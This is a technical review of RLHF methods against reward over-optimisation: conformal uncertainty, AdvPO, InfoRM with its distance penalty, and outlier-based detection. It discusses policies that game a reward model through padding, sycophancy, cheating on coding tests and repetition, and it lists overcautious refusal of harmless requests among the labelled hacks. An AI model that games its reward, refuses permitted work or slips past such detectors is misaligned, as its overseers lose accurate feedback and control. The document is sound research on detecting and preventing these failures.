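The ensemble used smaller reward models, which probably gave less accurate rewards. The experiment does not separate this effect from the quality of the uncertainty estimates, so the large lead over the ensemble does not show that the confidence width is a better estimate. In the comparison with PPO, Zhang and colleagues kept the PPO checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts, which can favour a checkpoint that has already over-optimised. Stopping PPO earlier might have closed some of the gap.

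### Calibrating the uncertainty on held-out data

Conformal prediction can set the size of the margins from data. Its simplest form, split conformal prediction, measures a model's errors on held-out examples and uses roughly their 90th percentile as the margin for every new prediction. If the new examples come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the intervals contain the true value at least 90% of the time, even if the model is inaccurate.

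A margin that is the same for every response has no effect as a penalty, because subtracting it leaves the differences between rewards unchanged. One solution is to divide each held-out error by √(e'M⁻¹e) before taking the percentile, and use that percentile as b. This requires true rewards for the held-out responses, such as human ratings or scores from a gold model.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, instead have the reward model predict a distribution. They add a small neural network to the encoder of an existing reward model and train it to predict several quantiles of the reward. The loss for each quantile weights errors differently depending on their direction. For the 90% quantile, a prediction that is one point too low adds 0.9 to the loss and one that is a point too high adds 0.1, so the best prediction has 90% of the rewards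 below it. They use the median as the reward. Training needs a numerical rating for each response, so the method does not work directly on comparisons.

The quantiles divide the range of rewards into K intervals, each of which should contain an equal share of the ratings. Calibration then works as follows:

1. For every m from 1 to K, find the shortest block of m neighbouring intervals for each held-out response.
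2. Record the smallest m whose block contains the actual rating.
3. Choose the m that is large enough for about 90% of the held-out responses, and use the shortest block of that many intervals for every new response.

With K = 20, accurate quantiles would give blocks of about 18 intervals. If the quantiles were too close together, calibration might give 19. Every response's block has the same number of intervals, but the block's total width varies and serves as the uncertainty.

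The guarantee holds on average over all responses, so it would still be true if the intervals covered every rating for the easy 80% of responses and only half the ratings for the difficult 20%. Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches 90% for almost every individual response as the calibration set grows. They assume that the learned quantiles converge to the true ones and that each reward distribution has a single peak.

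Like PURM's standard deviations, these intervals mainly measure noise in people's judgements. For responses unlike the training data, the network could predict quantiles that are wrong but close together.

### What policy training does to the guarantee

Conformal coverage depends on new responses resembling the held-out ones, and policy training makes them less alike. Suppose that the intervals cover 90% of the SFT model's responses and that the other 10% are all overrated and score higher than every covered response. Picking the best of 16 responses by score then selects an overrated one whenever the 16 include one, which happens 81% of the time, so coverage of the selected response falls to 19%. With 64 responses it falls to about 0.1%. The reward model and its intervals are the same in both cases, and best-of-16 sampling has a KL divergence of only about 1.8 from the SFT model.

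*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the total variation distance between the held-out and new distributions as a general upper limit on the loss of coverage. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0.78 for best-of-16 sampling, so the guarantee falls from 90% to 12%. For best-of-64 it is 0.92, which leaves no guarantee.

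A change in the responses does not always reduce coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a tighter limit on the loss of coverage that depends only on how the distribution of the prediction errors changes. If the policy switched to a different topic on which the reward model was equally accurate, coverage would not fall. But over-optimisation changes the errors, because it selects responses that the reward model overrates.

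Another approach gives more weight to held-out responses that the new policy is more likely to produce. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reviews such methods and reports that the necessary probability ratios are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces. Policy training also makes the data dependent, since each policy reflects earlier observations and determines which responses come next. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) explains that guarantees for independent data therefore do not apply directly. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift may make their intervals less reliable and leave recalibration during training to future work.

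### Using the intervals in GRPO

Subtracting a penalty can have an all-or-nothing effect in GRPO, because the algorithm then divides by the group's standard deviation. The earlier group had rewards of 1, 1, 1 and a mistaken 5. If the uncertainties are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.5, setting γ = 3 gives penalised rewards of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, and the advantages are exactly the same as without a penalty. With γ = 4, the last response drops below the others and all four advantages change sign.

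Pan and colleagues shrink the advantages of uncertain responses instead. They convert each interval into a noise variance v_i and subtract the group's average noise variance from the variance of its rewards, which leaves an estimate s² of the real differences in quality. The new advantage is

A_i = s²/(s² + v_i) · (r_i − mean)/s.

If the uncertainties in the example are standard deviations, s² is 2.41. The last response's advantage falls from 1.73 to 1.00, while each of the other advantages falls only from −0.58 to −0.63.

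The sound responses still have negative advantages because the formula keeps the ordinary group mean, which includes the mistaken score. The same problem occurs in Pan and colleagues' example, where a helpful response scores 8 and a padded one wrongly scores 20, raising the group mean to 9. Their weights can reduce the padded response's advantage almost to zero, but the helpful response remains below the mean, so training still makes it less likely.

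The conversion from interval to variance also appears to contain an error. For normally distributed noise, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the centre. Pan and colleagues divide the full width of the interval by 1.645, which makes the variance four times too large. In the example, the larger variance reduces the last response's advantage to 0.25 but changes the others to −1.00. The update would then mostly make the three sound responses less likely. Dividing half the width by 1.645 would correct the error.

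The published experiments test only the reward model. On three datasets of rated responses, Pan and colleagues selected the half of the test responses with the lowest uncertainty and measured how well the predicted rewards matched the ratings. The table gives R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best competing method | Pan and colleagues |
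|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

The method came first on all three datasets, though by small margins on the first two. R² depends on the accuracy of the predictions as well as on how informative the uncertainty is, and each method chose its own half of the data, so the scores do not measure the quality of the intervals alone. The test responses came from the datasets' test sets, not from a policy trained to maximize reward. The abstract states that the method reduces reward hacking, but the paper reports no policy training and lists tests in online RLHF as future work.

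## Penalising the policy's average response

A penalty on each response scores every response separately at its lowest plausible reward. In the two-dimensional example, M is diagonal with entries 100 and 4, b is 1 and the trained head φ̂ is (1, 1). Response A, at (2, 0), has its lowest plausible reward under the head (0.9, 1), and response B, at (0, 2), has its lowest under (1, 0.5). Both rewards could be that low at once only if the true head were (0.9, 0.5), which lies outside the confidence region. Zhang and colleagues' training method, Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO), instead uses one head for all responses. It finds the head in the region that gives the policy the lowest average reward, and trains the policy against that head.

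### Finding the worst head

AdvPO chooses the policy π that maximises

min over φ of { E[φ'e(x, y)] − E[φ'e(x, y_ref)] } − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT),

where the minimum covers all heads with (φ − φ̂)'M(φ − φ̂) ≤ b². The first average is over the policy's own responses. The second is over reference responses, which are acceptable answers to the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues start from a minimum over all the parameters of the reward model, but that problem is intractable, so they vary only the head and ignore the remainder term from the encoder.

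Because the reward is an inner product, only the average embeddings matter. Let

g = E[e(x, y)] − E[e(x, y_ref)].

The expression in braces is then g'φ. To minimise it within the region, introduce a Lagrange multiplier τ and minimise

g'φ + (τ/2) · [ (φ − φ̂)'M(φ − φ̂) − b² ].

Setting the derivative with respect to φ to zero gives φ = φ̂ − M⁻¹g/τ. A linear function reaches its minimum on the edge of the region, so (φ − φ̂)'M(φ − φ̂) equals b² and τ = √(g'M⁻¹g)/b. The worst head is therefore

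φ_worst = φ̂ − b M⁻¹g / √(g'M⁻¹g),

and the policy's lowest plausible lead over the references is

g'φ_worst = g'φ̂ − b √(g'M⁻¹g).

The total penalty, b√(g'M⁻¹g), is the confidence width of g, as if the policy's average departure from the references were a single response.

This is the lower bound that Zhu and colleagues calculate for each policy, with the references' mean embedding as their vector v, except that they use M_diff. AdvPO keeps M_single, so the gap in the proof of the confidence region affects it too. AdvPO's main contribution is a practical way to train a language model on such a bound.

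PPO needs a reward for each response, not just for the average. When the policy changes slightly, the total penalty changes as it would if the worst head stayed where it was, because moving the head a little along the edge of the region has no first-order effect at the minimum. An ordinary PPO update can therefore use the rewards that the worst head gives:

r_adj(x, y) = r(x, y) − b e(x, y)'M⁻¹g / √(g'M⁻¹g).

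Training then recalculates the worst head for the next batch.

If a policy gives A and B equally often and no references are used, g is the average embedding (1, 1). Then g'M⁻¹g = 1/100 + 1/4 = 0.26, and the total penalty is √0.26 ≈ 0.51. The worst head is (0.98, 0.51). Its second weight is lowered much more than its first because the training data cover the second direction poorly. The table compares the rewards under this head with the rewards from subtracting each response's own width.

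| Response | Original reward | Minus its own width | AdvPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.80 | 1.96 |
| B | 2 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Average | 2 | 1.40 | 1.49 |

AdvPO can also raise a response's reward. A response at (2, −1) has an original reward of 1 and a width of 0.54, but the worst head gives it 1.45. This is because lowering the second weight reduces the policy's average reward but raises the reward of a response whose second entry is negative.

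### Why the total penalty is smaller

Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic than a penalty on each response. The length of an average of vectors is never more than the average of their lengths, and this remains true when M⁻¹ defines length. So

b √(g'M⁻¹g) ≤ b · E[ √(z'M⁻¹z) ],

where z is a response's embedding, minus that of its reference if there is one. In the example, the left side is 0.51 and the right side is 0.60. The two sides are equal only if all the vectors point in the same direction. With many dimensions the difference can be large. If 64 equally common responses each have a width of 1 and their vectors are perpendicular to one another (again as measured by M⁻¹), the total penalty is 1/8 instead of 1.

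The smaller penalty gives a valid bound on the average reward if the true head is in the region, because every response's error comes from the same wrong weights and errors in opposite directions cancel. For instance, if the second weight is 0.5 too high, a response at (0, 2) scores one point too much and a response at (0, −2) scores one point too little, so their average score is correct.

The proof doesn't show that AdvPO produces better policies. Policy training depends on differences between rewards, and in the table A leads B by 0.94 under AdvPO but by only 0.80 with separate widths. At this point AdvPO pushes the policy away from B more strongly, despite its smaller total penalty. The proof also uses the same b for both penalties, but anyone who finds the per-response penalty too pessimistic can reduce its coefficient. Although Zhang and colleagues state the result as a comparison with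 earlier ensemble methods, the proof covers only a penalty equal to the confidence width, not one based on the variance of an ensemble.

The two methods can also favour different policies. With β = 0, a per-response penalty favours always giving A, while AdvPO favours giving A 96% of the time and B 4%, which lowers the total penalty from 0.200 to 0.196. If the policy gave only A, the worst head would be (0.9, 1), and B would then have the higher adjusted reward, 2.0 against 1.8. Including a small share of B spreads the risk over two weights, which cannot both be at their lowest at once.

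Averaging can also weaken the penalty on rare errors. Suppose that 99% of a policy's responses differ from their references by (2, 0), and the other 1% use an exploit and differ by (0, 10). The width of the exploit is 5, but AdvPO reduces its lead over the reference by only 1.2, because the common responses largely determine the worst head. If 10% of responses use the exploit, the reduction is 4.7. AdvPO therefore resists an exploit mainly once it has become common. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* criticises the use of one shared head for similar reasons, and its reimplementation of AdvPO had mixed results.

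### What the reference responses do

Subtracting the references cancels features that every answer to a prompt shares. It also makes the references the safe default, because a policy whose average embedding matches theirs has g = 0 and receives no penalty.

If the true head is in the region and the policy can reproduce the references, the optimal policy's true average reward can fall below the references' by at most β times the KL divergence between the references' distribution and the SFT model. This is because reproducing the references would give a lowest plausible lead of zero, minus that KL penalty, and the optimal policy does at least as well on the objective. If the references come from the SFT model, the penalty is zero, so the optimal policy is at least as good as the SFT model on average. In practice the guarantee is only approximate, since researchers tune b and PPO may not find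 the optimum.

Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit differently, by splitting the penalty into a part that discourages uncertain directions and a part that draws the policy towards the references' mean embedding. They argue that this helps as long as the references have a positive true reward on average. But the zero point of the rewards is arbitrary, so it matters more whether the references are better than what the policy would otherwise produce.

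Poor references can make the policy worse. The next table again assumes a policy that gives A and B equally often, with b = 1. The total penalty is 0.51 in all three cases.

| References | g | Worst head | Adjusted reward of A | Adjusted reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (0.98, 0.51) | 1.96 | 1.02 |
| Always A | (−1, 1) | (1.02, 0.51) | 2.04 | 1.02 |
| Always B | (1, −1) | (0.98, 1.49) | 1.96 | 2.98 |

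If the references are always B, AdvPO moves the policy towards B, even though B's reward is much less certain than A's. AdvPO now considers the worst case for the difference between the policy's reward and B's, and for a policy that differs from B, that worst case is a high reward for B. Once the policy gives only B, it would switch to A only if A scored at least 1.02 points more. If B's true reward is 1, the lowest plausible value, the policy's reward is about a point lower than it would be with A.

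The references can be responses that people have approved or responses from the SFT model. In their experiments with a gold model, Zhang and colleagues used the chosen response to each prompt in the preference dataset. A chosen response is only the better of two, so it can still be poor. Zhang and colleagues say the references vary in quality in the Anthropic HH dialogues and are much better in the TL;DR summaries, and they attribute AdvPO's larger gains on TL;DR to this difference.

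### Implementation

Zhang and colleagues define g as an average over all prompts and do not specify how to estimate it during training. The natural choice is the average over the current batch, which leads to the following procedure:

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in the batch, and the reward model computes its score and embedding.
2. Average these embeddings and subtract the average embedding of the references for the same prompts. This gives the estimate of g.
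3. Calculate b M⁻¹g / √(g'M⁻¹g) once for the batch.
4. Subtract this vector's inner product with each response's embedding from that response's score, and use the results in the PPO update.

The objective also subtracts the reference's adjusted reward from the response's. For a fixed worst head, the subtracted reward is the same for every response to a prompt, so it acts as a baseline.

The extra computation is even smaller than for per-response widths, because the multiplication by M⁻¹ happens once per batch instead of once per response. With d = 4,096, each response then needs only 4,096 more multiplications. The references don't change during training, so the reward model can process them beforehand. However, it must process the whole batch before any response can receive its adjusted reward.

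The batch estimate of g is noisy. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 64. Suppose that the references come from the SFT model and training has just begun, so the true g is zero. If the 64 differences from the references are perpendicular and each has a width of 1, the estimated g has a width of 1/8. The worst head still lies on the edge of the region, at full distance from φ̂, and chance alone determines its direction. Larger batches would reduce the noise. A running average of g over several batches would too, but it would react more slowly when the policy changes.

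Zhang and colleagues chose b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15, looking for a value that kept the average uncertainty stable late in training and gave a high reward on validation prompts. Every 100 steps, they had the policy answer these prompts and recorded its average reward. In the main experiments, they selected an AdvPO checkpoint with a high reward "without a continuous increase in uncertainty", whereas for PPO they kept the checkpoint with the highest reward.

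The different checkpoint rules make the results harder to interpret. Rising uncertainty can be a sign of over-optimisation, so AdvPO's rule is a form of early stopping that PPO did not have. A fairer comparison would select PPO checkpoints by the same rule, which requires only M⁻¹ and the embeddings.

Some evidence supports using the average uncertainty in this way. In the PPO runs with a gold model, the correlation between the confidence width and the gap between proxy and gold reward was 0.984 on Anthropic HH and 0.994 on TL;DR. The corresponding correlations were 0.980 and 0.909 for an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter reward models, and 0.787 and −0.594 for an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models. These figures compare averages over the course of training, so they support monitoring the average width more than trusting the widths of individual responses.

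Reward scaling needed changes too. The PPO implementation divided rewards by their running standard deviation, which kept increasing, so the rewards shrank. Removing the division improved the results. Zhang and colleagues then found that subtracting a penalty had an effect similar to lowering the learning rate, so they multiplied the adjusted rewards by a factor to restore the original scale.

They describe this factor as the ratio of the running mean of the adjusted reward to that of the original reward, which seems inverted. In the example, the adjusted mean is 1.49 and the original mean is 2. Multiplying by 1.49/2 would reduce the adjusted mean to 1.11, whereas multiplying by 2/1.49 would restore it to 2. Even the corrected ratio is risky, because a mean reward can be close to zero or negative, especially after subtracting the references' rewards. A ratio of standard deviations would avoid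 this problem. Any factor above 1 also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward.

### Over-optimisation with a gold model

Zhang and colleagues first compared AdvPO with PPO in the gold-model set-up they had used for the uncertainty estimates, again without a KL penalty (β = 0). Under PPO, the proxy reward rose strongly on both datasets while the gold reward peaked and then fell. AdvPO kept the gold reward high, and its policy stayed much closer to the SFT model than PPO's did.

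The average uncertainty of the responses stayed stable under AdvPO and rose considerably under PPO. This confirms that the penalty affects the policy as intended, but it is weak evidence that the responses are better, because AdvPO trains the policy to keep its average uncertainty low. The gold reward is better evidence because neither method trains on it.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. PPO ran without a KL penalty (β = 0), whereas AdvPO was penalised for moving away from the chosen responses. Even a crude penalty might have prevented much of the decline, as a strong enough KL penalty can. The experiment did not include PPO with a tuned KL penalty or PPO with the same references. It shows that AdvPO can reduce severe over-optimisation, but not that the uncertainty estimate was responsible.

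### Comparisons with other methods

The main experiments used the same set-up as the test of LWUN-s, the per-response penalty based on the confidence width. The reward models learned from human preferences, GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and people settled ties and conflicting verdicts. GPT-4 was instructed to ignore length when judging the Anthropic HH responses, and the human judges were instructed to prefer concise TL;DR summaries that kept the essential points.

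The table shows AdvPO's results in percent, with 200 prompts for Anthropic HH and 100 for TL;DR. The number after each ± is the standard error of the margin, calculated with the same formula as for LWUN-s.

| Opponent | HH: win / tie / loss | HH: margin | TL;DR: win / tie / loss | TL;DR: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | +11 ± 5.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 | +57 ± 7.8 |
| PPO with references | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | +10.5 ± 5.4 | 55 / 6 / 39 | +16 ± 9.6 |
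| LWUN-s | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | +11.5 ± 5.4 | 67 / 3 / 30 | +37 ± 9.1 |
| Ensemble of five LoRA adapters | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19 | +46.5 ± 5.6 | 84 / 0 / 16 | +68 ± 7.3 |
| Ensemble of three 3B models | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | +12.5 ± 6.0 | 77 / 3 / 20 | +57 ± 8.0 |
| The same 3B ensemble with references | 38 / 40.5 / 21.5 | +16.5 ± 5.3 | 76 / 5 / 19 | +57 ± 7.9 |
| Ensemble of three 7B models | 29.3 / 48.8 / 21.9 | +7.4 ± 5.0 | 60 / 7 / 33 | +27 ± 9.3 |
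| AdvPO without references | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | +6 ± 5.8 | 74 / 9 / 17 | +57 ± 7.6 |

AdvPO was ahead in all 16 comparisons. On Anthropic HH, most of its leads are only about two standard errors, and its leads over the 7B ensemble and over AdvPO without references could easily be chance. The 7B ensemble's shares on that dataset are not multiples of 0.5%, so they cannot come from exactly 200 prompts. If there were fewer prompts, the standard error is larger than shown.

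AdvPO leads the 7B ensemble on TL;DR by 2.9 standard errors and needs one reward model instead of three. But that ensemble had no references, so the result doesn't show that the confidence width is a better uncertainty estimate. LWUN-s had no references either, so AdvPO's lead over it doesn't show that penalising the average response is better than penalising each response.

### Separating the references from the uncertainty

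On TL;DR, AdvPO's margin is +57 over PPO but only +16 over PPO with references. The second figure is the better measure of what the uncertainty penalty adds, and it is only 1.7 standard errors from zero. The version without references shows how much the penalty achieves alone. A preprint version of Zhang and colleagues' paper compares it with PPO, and its margins are +7 on Anthropic HH and +6 on TL;DR, both well within the range of chance. (The TL;DR shares for that comparison add up to only 95%.)

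Under the Bradley-Terry model, differences in points add up across comparisons, unlike margins in percent. The difference in points between two policies is the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, ignoring ties. For AdvPO against PPO on TL;DR, this is log(75/18) = 1.43. The table gives the four comparisons that separate the two effects, along with the total.

| Effect | Comparison | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
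|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | AdvPO against PPO | 0.44 | 1.43 |
| Penalty, with references | AdvPO against PPO with references | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Penalty, without references | AdvPO without references against PPO | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| References, with penalty | AdvPO against AdvPO without references | 0.18 | 1.47 |
| References, without penalty | First row minus second | 0.09 | 1.08 |

The standard errors of the direct comparisons are between 0.17 and 0.27. On TL;DR, the references account for at least three-quarters of the total improvement. The penalty's effect is positive in all four estimates and averages 0.26, a plausible but modest benefit that corresponds to winning about 57% of the comparisons that aren't ties. On Anthropic HH, the penalty seems to matter more than the references, but the differences are too small to be sure.

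It is surprising that references help PPO so much. Without an uncertainty penalty, a reference only subtracts a constant from the rewards of all responses to its prompt, which does not change the optimal policy. The benefit must come from the training process. Subtracting the reference's reward may help by removing differences between easy and difficult prompts, which PPO's value function would otherwise have to learn. GRPO already removes these differences by subtracting the group mean, so references might help less there.

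Differences between training runs could also explain part of the effect. Zhang and colleagues did not compare PPO with references directly to plain PPO, and the 3B ensemble lost to AdvPO by 57 points on TL;DR with or without references. The margin of LWUN-s over PPO on TL;DR also changed from +43.6 in the paper's preprint to +20 in the NeurIPS version, while AdvPO's margin over PPO stayed the same. Only repeated runs with different random seeds could show how much the penalty contributes.

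## Penalising distance from the starting model's responses

AdvPO's references draw the policy towards the average embedding of acceptable answers, but its penalty still depends on which directions the preference data cover. A simpler approach ignores the preference data and penalises responses that differ from what the SFT model writes. The KL penalty already does this with token probabilities, but it penalises harmless changes of wording and barely penalises some exploits. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of a sycophantic tone, which a policy can adopt with hardly any effect on the KL divergence.

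Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure the distance inside a reward model instead. Their method needs a special kind of reward model, which Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *InfoRM*.

### A reward model with a bottleneck

InfoRM adds a narrow layer between the encoder and the score. A linear layer converts the last-layer embedding into the means and standard deviations of a normal distribution over a much shorter vector h, with 128 or 256 entries. The model draws h from this distribution, and a small neural network g turns h into the reward. Training maximises

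E[ log σ( g(h_c) − g(h_r) ) − ω · (KL_c + KL_r) ],

where h_c and h_r are the compressed vectors of the chosen and rejected responses. The first term is the usual reward-model objective. KL_c and KL_r measure how far each response's distribution is from a standard normal distribution, which is the same for every text, and ω sets the strength of the compression. In words, h should contain as much information as possible about which response people preferred, and as little as possible about anything else in the text. This is the information bottleneck principle.

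An entry of h with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 incurs no penalty, but it is pure noise. An entry with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 incurs a penalty of 2 units, or 0.2 after multiplying by an ω of 0.1. The encoder therefore uses an entry only if it improves the predicted preferences by more than its penalty.

Compression made little difference to accuracy on comparisons like those in the training data. On RewardBench, which differs from that data, InfoRM was 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary reward model, depending on the language model.

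Miao and colleagues say the bottleneck filters out features that are irrelevant to preference, such as length, and policies trained with InfoRM wrote shorter responses. But if annotators tend to choose longer answers, length predicts their choices, and the objective does not separate it from good reasons for preferring an answer. When length and useful detail are correlated, compression may drop whichever takes more information to encode.

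The best evidence for InfoRM comes from the gold-reward experiments in the 2024 paper, which used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The gold reward fell late in training with an ordinary reward model but kept rising with InfoRM, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. A KL penalty helped the ordinary reward model up to a coefficient of about 0.001, but larger coefficients lowered the final gold reward, and no coefficient matched InfoRM.

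A later test of InfoRM by other researchers, reported in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. InfoRM reduced sycophancy, padding and cheating on coding tests, but in the sycophancy experiments its helpfulness score was 12 to 15 points below that of plain PPO.

### Mahalanobis distance and the IBL penalty

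To measure how unusual a response is, Miao and colleagues compute h for many responses from the SFT model and calculate their mean μ and covariance matrix S. The Mahalanobis distance of a new response is

D(x, y) = √( (h − μ)' S⁻¹ (h − μ) ).

D resembles the confidence width, with S in place of M and μ as the reference vector. Suppose that h has two entries, that μ is (3, 1), and that S is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.25, so the SFT responses have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Responses at (5, 1) and (3, 3) are both a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean. But the first is one standard deviation away, so D = 1, while the second is four standard deviations away, so D = 4.

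The penalty, which they call IBL (information bottleneck latent regularisation), replaces the reward with

r(x, y) − γD(x, y).

Like the other per-response penalties, this distance penalty needs no change to PPO. The mean and covariance stay fixed, so the penalty adds about 128² = 16,384 multiplications per response and, unlike a KL penalty, doesn't require running the SFT model during training. The policy can also reword its answers freely as long as the embedding h stays much the same.

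When h has 128 entries, even ordinary responses are far from the mean. If h is normally distributed, D² averages 128 for the SFT model's own responses, so a typical D is about 11.3. With γ = 0.1, the value Miao and colleagues recommend, such a response loses 1.13 points. An exploit that the reward model overrates by two points remains worthwhile unless its distance exceeds about 31.

The penalty is smallest when h equals μ, but the SFT model almost never writes a response whose h is near μ. A policy that gave every response an h close to μ would avoid the penalty, even if its answers had become much more alike. IBL scores each response separately and does nothing to preserve variety among them, although Miao and colleagues describe it as a constraint on the distribution of responses. A KL penalty does discourage this loss of variety.

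### The link to pessimism

Miao and colleagues present a proof that IBL is equivalent to pessimism. It treats the reward as linear in h and begins with the confidence region based on M_diff. The key assumption is that both responses in every comparison are independent draws from the SFT model's distribution. The variance of a difference between two independent draws is twice the variance of one draw, so for n comparisons

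M_diff ≈ 2nS.

The proof also assumes that h averages zero, but this is unnecessary because subtracting one response from the other removes any shared mean. Substituting 2nS into the confidence width, and measuring from μ as the reference vector, gives

b √( (h − μ)' M_diff⁻¹ (h − μ) ) ≈ (b/√(2n)) · D(x, y).

This is the IBL penalty with γ = b/√(2n).

One step in the proof treats AdvPO's objective, which uses a single worst-case head for all responses, as equal to a separate penalty on each response. The two are not equal in general. InfoRM's reward is also not linear in h, because g is a neural network.

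The penalty also seems too strong to be only a margin of error. With 170,000 comparisons, γ = 0.1 corresponds to a b of about 58, whereas Zhang and colleagues never used a b above 3.9. The scales of the rewards may differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. The penalty also doesn't depend on the amount of preference data. Ten times as many comparisons would shrink a confidence width to about a third, but S would stay the same because it is an average over SFT responses.

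The assumption about the covariance fails most obviously when the compared responses come from models other than the SFT model, as they did in Miao and colleagues' experiments. They trained their SFT models on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and their reward models on Anthropic's preference data. The comparisons may then cover directions in which the SFT model's responses hardly vary, and miss others in which they vary a lot.

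It can fail even if the SFT model wrote every response in the preference data. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they are not independent draws from the overall distribution. Suppose one entry of h mostly reflects the topic, with a variance of 9 between prompts and 0.01 between responses to the same prompt. This entry's variance in S is then 9.01, so the average squared difference per pair should be 18.02 according to the proof. The actual average is 0.02, because the topic cancels out when the two responses are subtracted. The distance therefore understates the uncertainty in this direction by a factor of 30. M_single has the same flaw. Calculating S from differences between two SFT responses to the same prompt would correct it, though anyone who has the preference data can use M_diff instead.

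### Counting outliers

The same distance can serve as a warning sign during training. If h is normally distributed with K entries, D² for the SFT model's responses follows a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom. This gives each new response a p-value, the probability that an SFT response would be at least as far from the mean. With two entries, the p-value is exp(−D²/2), which is 0.61 for the response at (5, 1) and 0.0003 for the one at (3, 3). Miao and colleagues flag responses with p below 0.01, which with 128 entries means a D² above about 168, or a distance above 13.0.

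The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses flagged as outliers. It should be about 1% at the start of training. In runs with ordinary reward models, it stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Calculating MOP requires running the responses through InfoRM, but the policy can train on any reward model.

A small p-value means that a response is unusual for the SFT model, not that it is probably hacked. The p-values are also only approximate. To make the SFT data look more normal, Miao and colleagues discard responses outside a high-probability ellipsoid, but this can make the covariance too small and the remaining distances too large. They also apply a mapping to h that makes hacked responses stand out more. It would be simpler to set the threshold at the 99th percentile of D among held-out SFT responses, which flags 1% of them whatever the distribution's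 shape.

Miao and colleagues use MOP for early stopping. With Llama2-7B and an ordinary reward model, stopping when MOP indicated hacking gave better win rates than either training to the end or adding a KL penalty. The 2024 paper had an explicit stopping rule for an earlier index, which was the sum of the distances between clusters of the policy's responses and their nearest SFT responses, weighted by cluster size. Training stopped when the index changed by more than ten times its average previous change. That paper notes that such monitoring reacts with some delay.

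MOP can also guide the choice of settings. It rose late in training when either ω or γ was below 0.1, and values of 0.1 for both gave the best win rates. However, MOP can be used to detect only a γ that is too small. IBL penalises the distance that MOP counts, so a larger γ will normally lower MOP even when the penalty has become too strong. Detecting a γ that is too large therefore requires a separate measure of quality.

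### Whether hacked responses are outliers

IBL and MOP both assume that hacked responses are far from the SFT model's. Miao and colleagues tested this with Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 15 datasets, including chat, factual questions and safety prompts. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it severely repeated itself, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. In the plots for every model and dataset, hacked responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the SFT responses, while the policy's other responses mostly overlapped with the SFT responses. Euclidean and cosine distance did not clearly separate hacked responses from the others on Llama2-7B with the AlpacaFarm dataset.

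The consistency across models is encouraging, but the test covers only conspicuous failures. An SFT model rarely repeats the same sentence many times, so we would expect such a response to be an outlier. A fluent answer with an invented fact would not meet any of GPT-4's criteria for hacking. The criteria also ignore the reward, so a response could count as hacked even if the reward model correctly gave it a low score.

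GPT-4's labels may contain errors. *RH-Detect* (2026) tested language models as detectors of reward hacking and found that they ranged from strong to unreliable. On open-ended tasks, a model had an 82% to 96% chance of ranking a random hacked response as more suspicious than a random sound one. A sample of human labels would show how far Miao and colleagues' results depend on GPT-4's judgement.

The pattern was much weaker in ordinary reward models. Their embeddings were more spread out, and many outliers were not hacked responses. Miao and colleagues conclude that IBL and MOP work only with InfoRM. But the published comparison uses t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions and does not reliably preserve large distances. A better test would calculate Mahalanobis distances from the ordinary embeddings and check how well they predict the labels. With d = 4,096, this would need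 many more than 4,096 SFT responses, since S has no inverse with fewer than 4,096.

Ordinary embeddings seem to contain the information needed to tell hacked responses from sound ones. Beigi and colleagues compared sound and hacked responses that an ordinary reward model scored about equally highly. The two groups separated in the model's last-layer embeddings along the direction from the rejected to the chosen response for the same prompt. Finding that direction requires preference labels, while measuring distance from the SFT responses does not. So hacked responses can be recognisable in an ordinary reward model's embeddings without being outliers.

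### Win rates

In their main experiments, Miao and colleagues trained policies on equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts and used GPT-4 to compare the responses. The table shows wins minus losses for InfoRM with IBL, as a percentage of comparisons. Both opponents also use InfoRM, so only the penalty differs.

| Language model | No penalty: helpful | No penalty: harmless | KL penalty: helpful | KL penalty: harmless |
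|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | +4.0 | +22.9 | +44.0 | +5.8 |
| Llama3-8B | +5.0 | +25.7 | +45.6 | +6.0 |
| Mistral-7B | +12.1 | +21.7 | +34.8 | +6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +3.4 | +15.2 | +34.2 | +4.1 |

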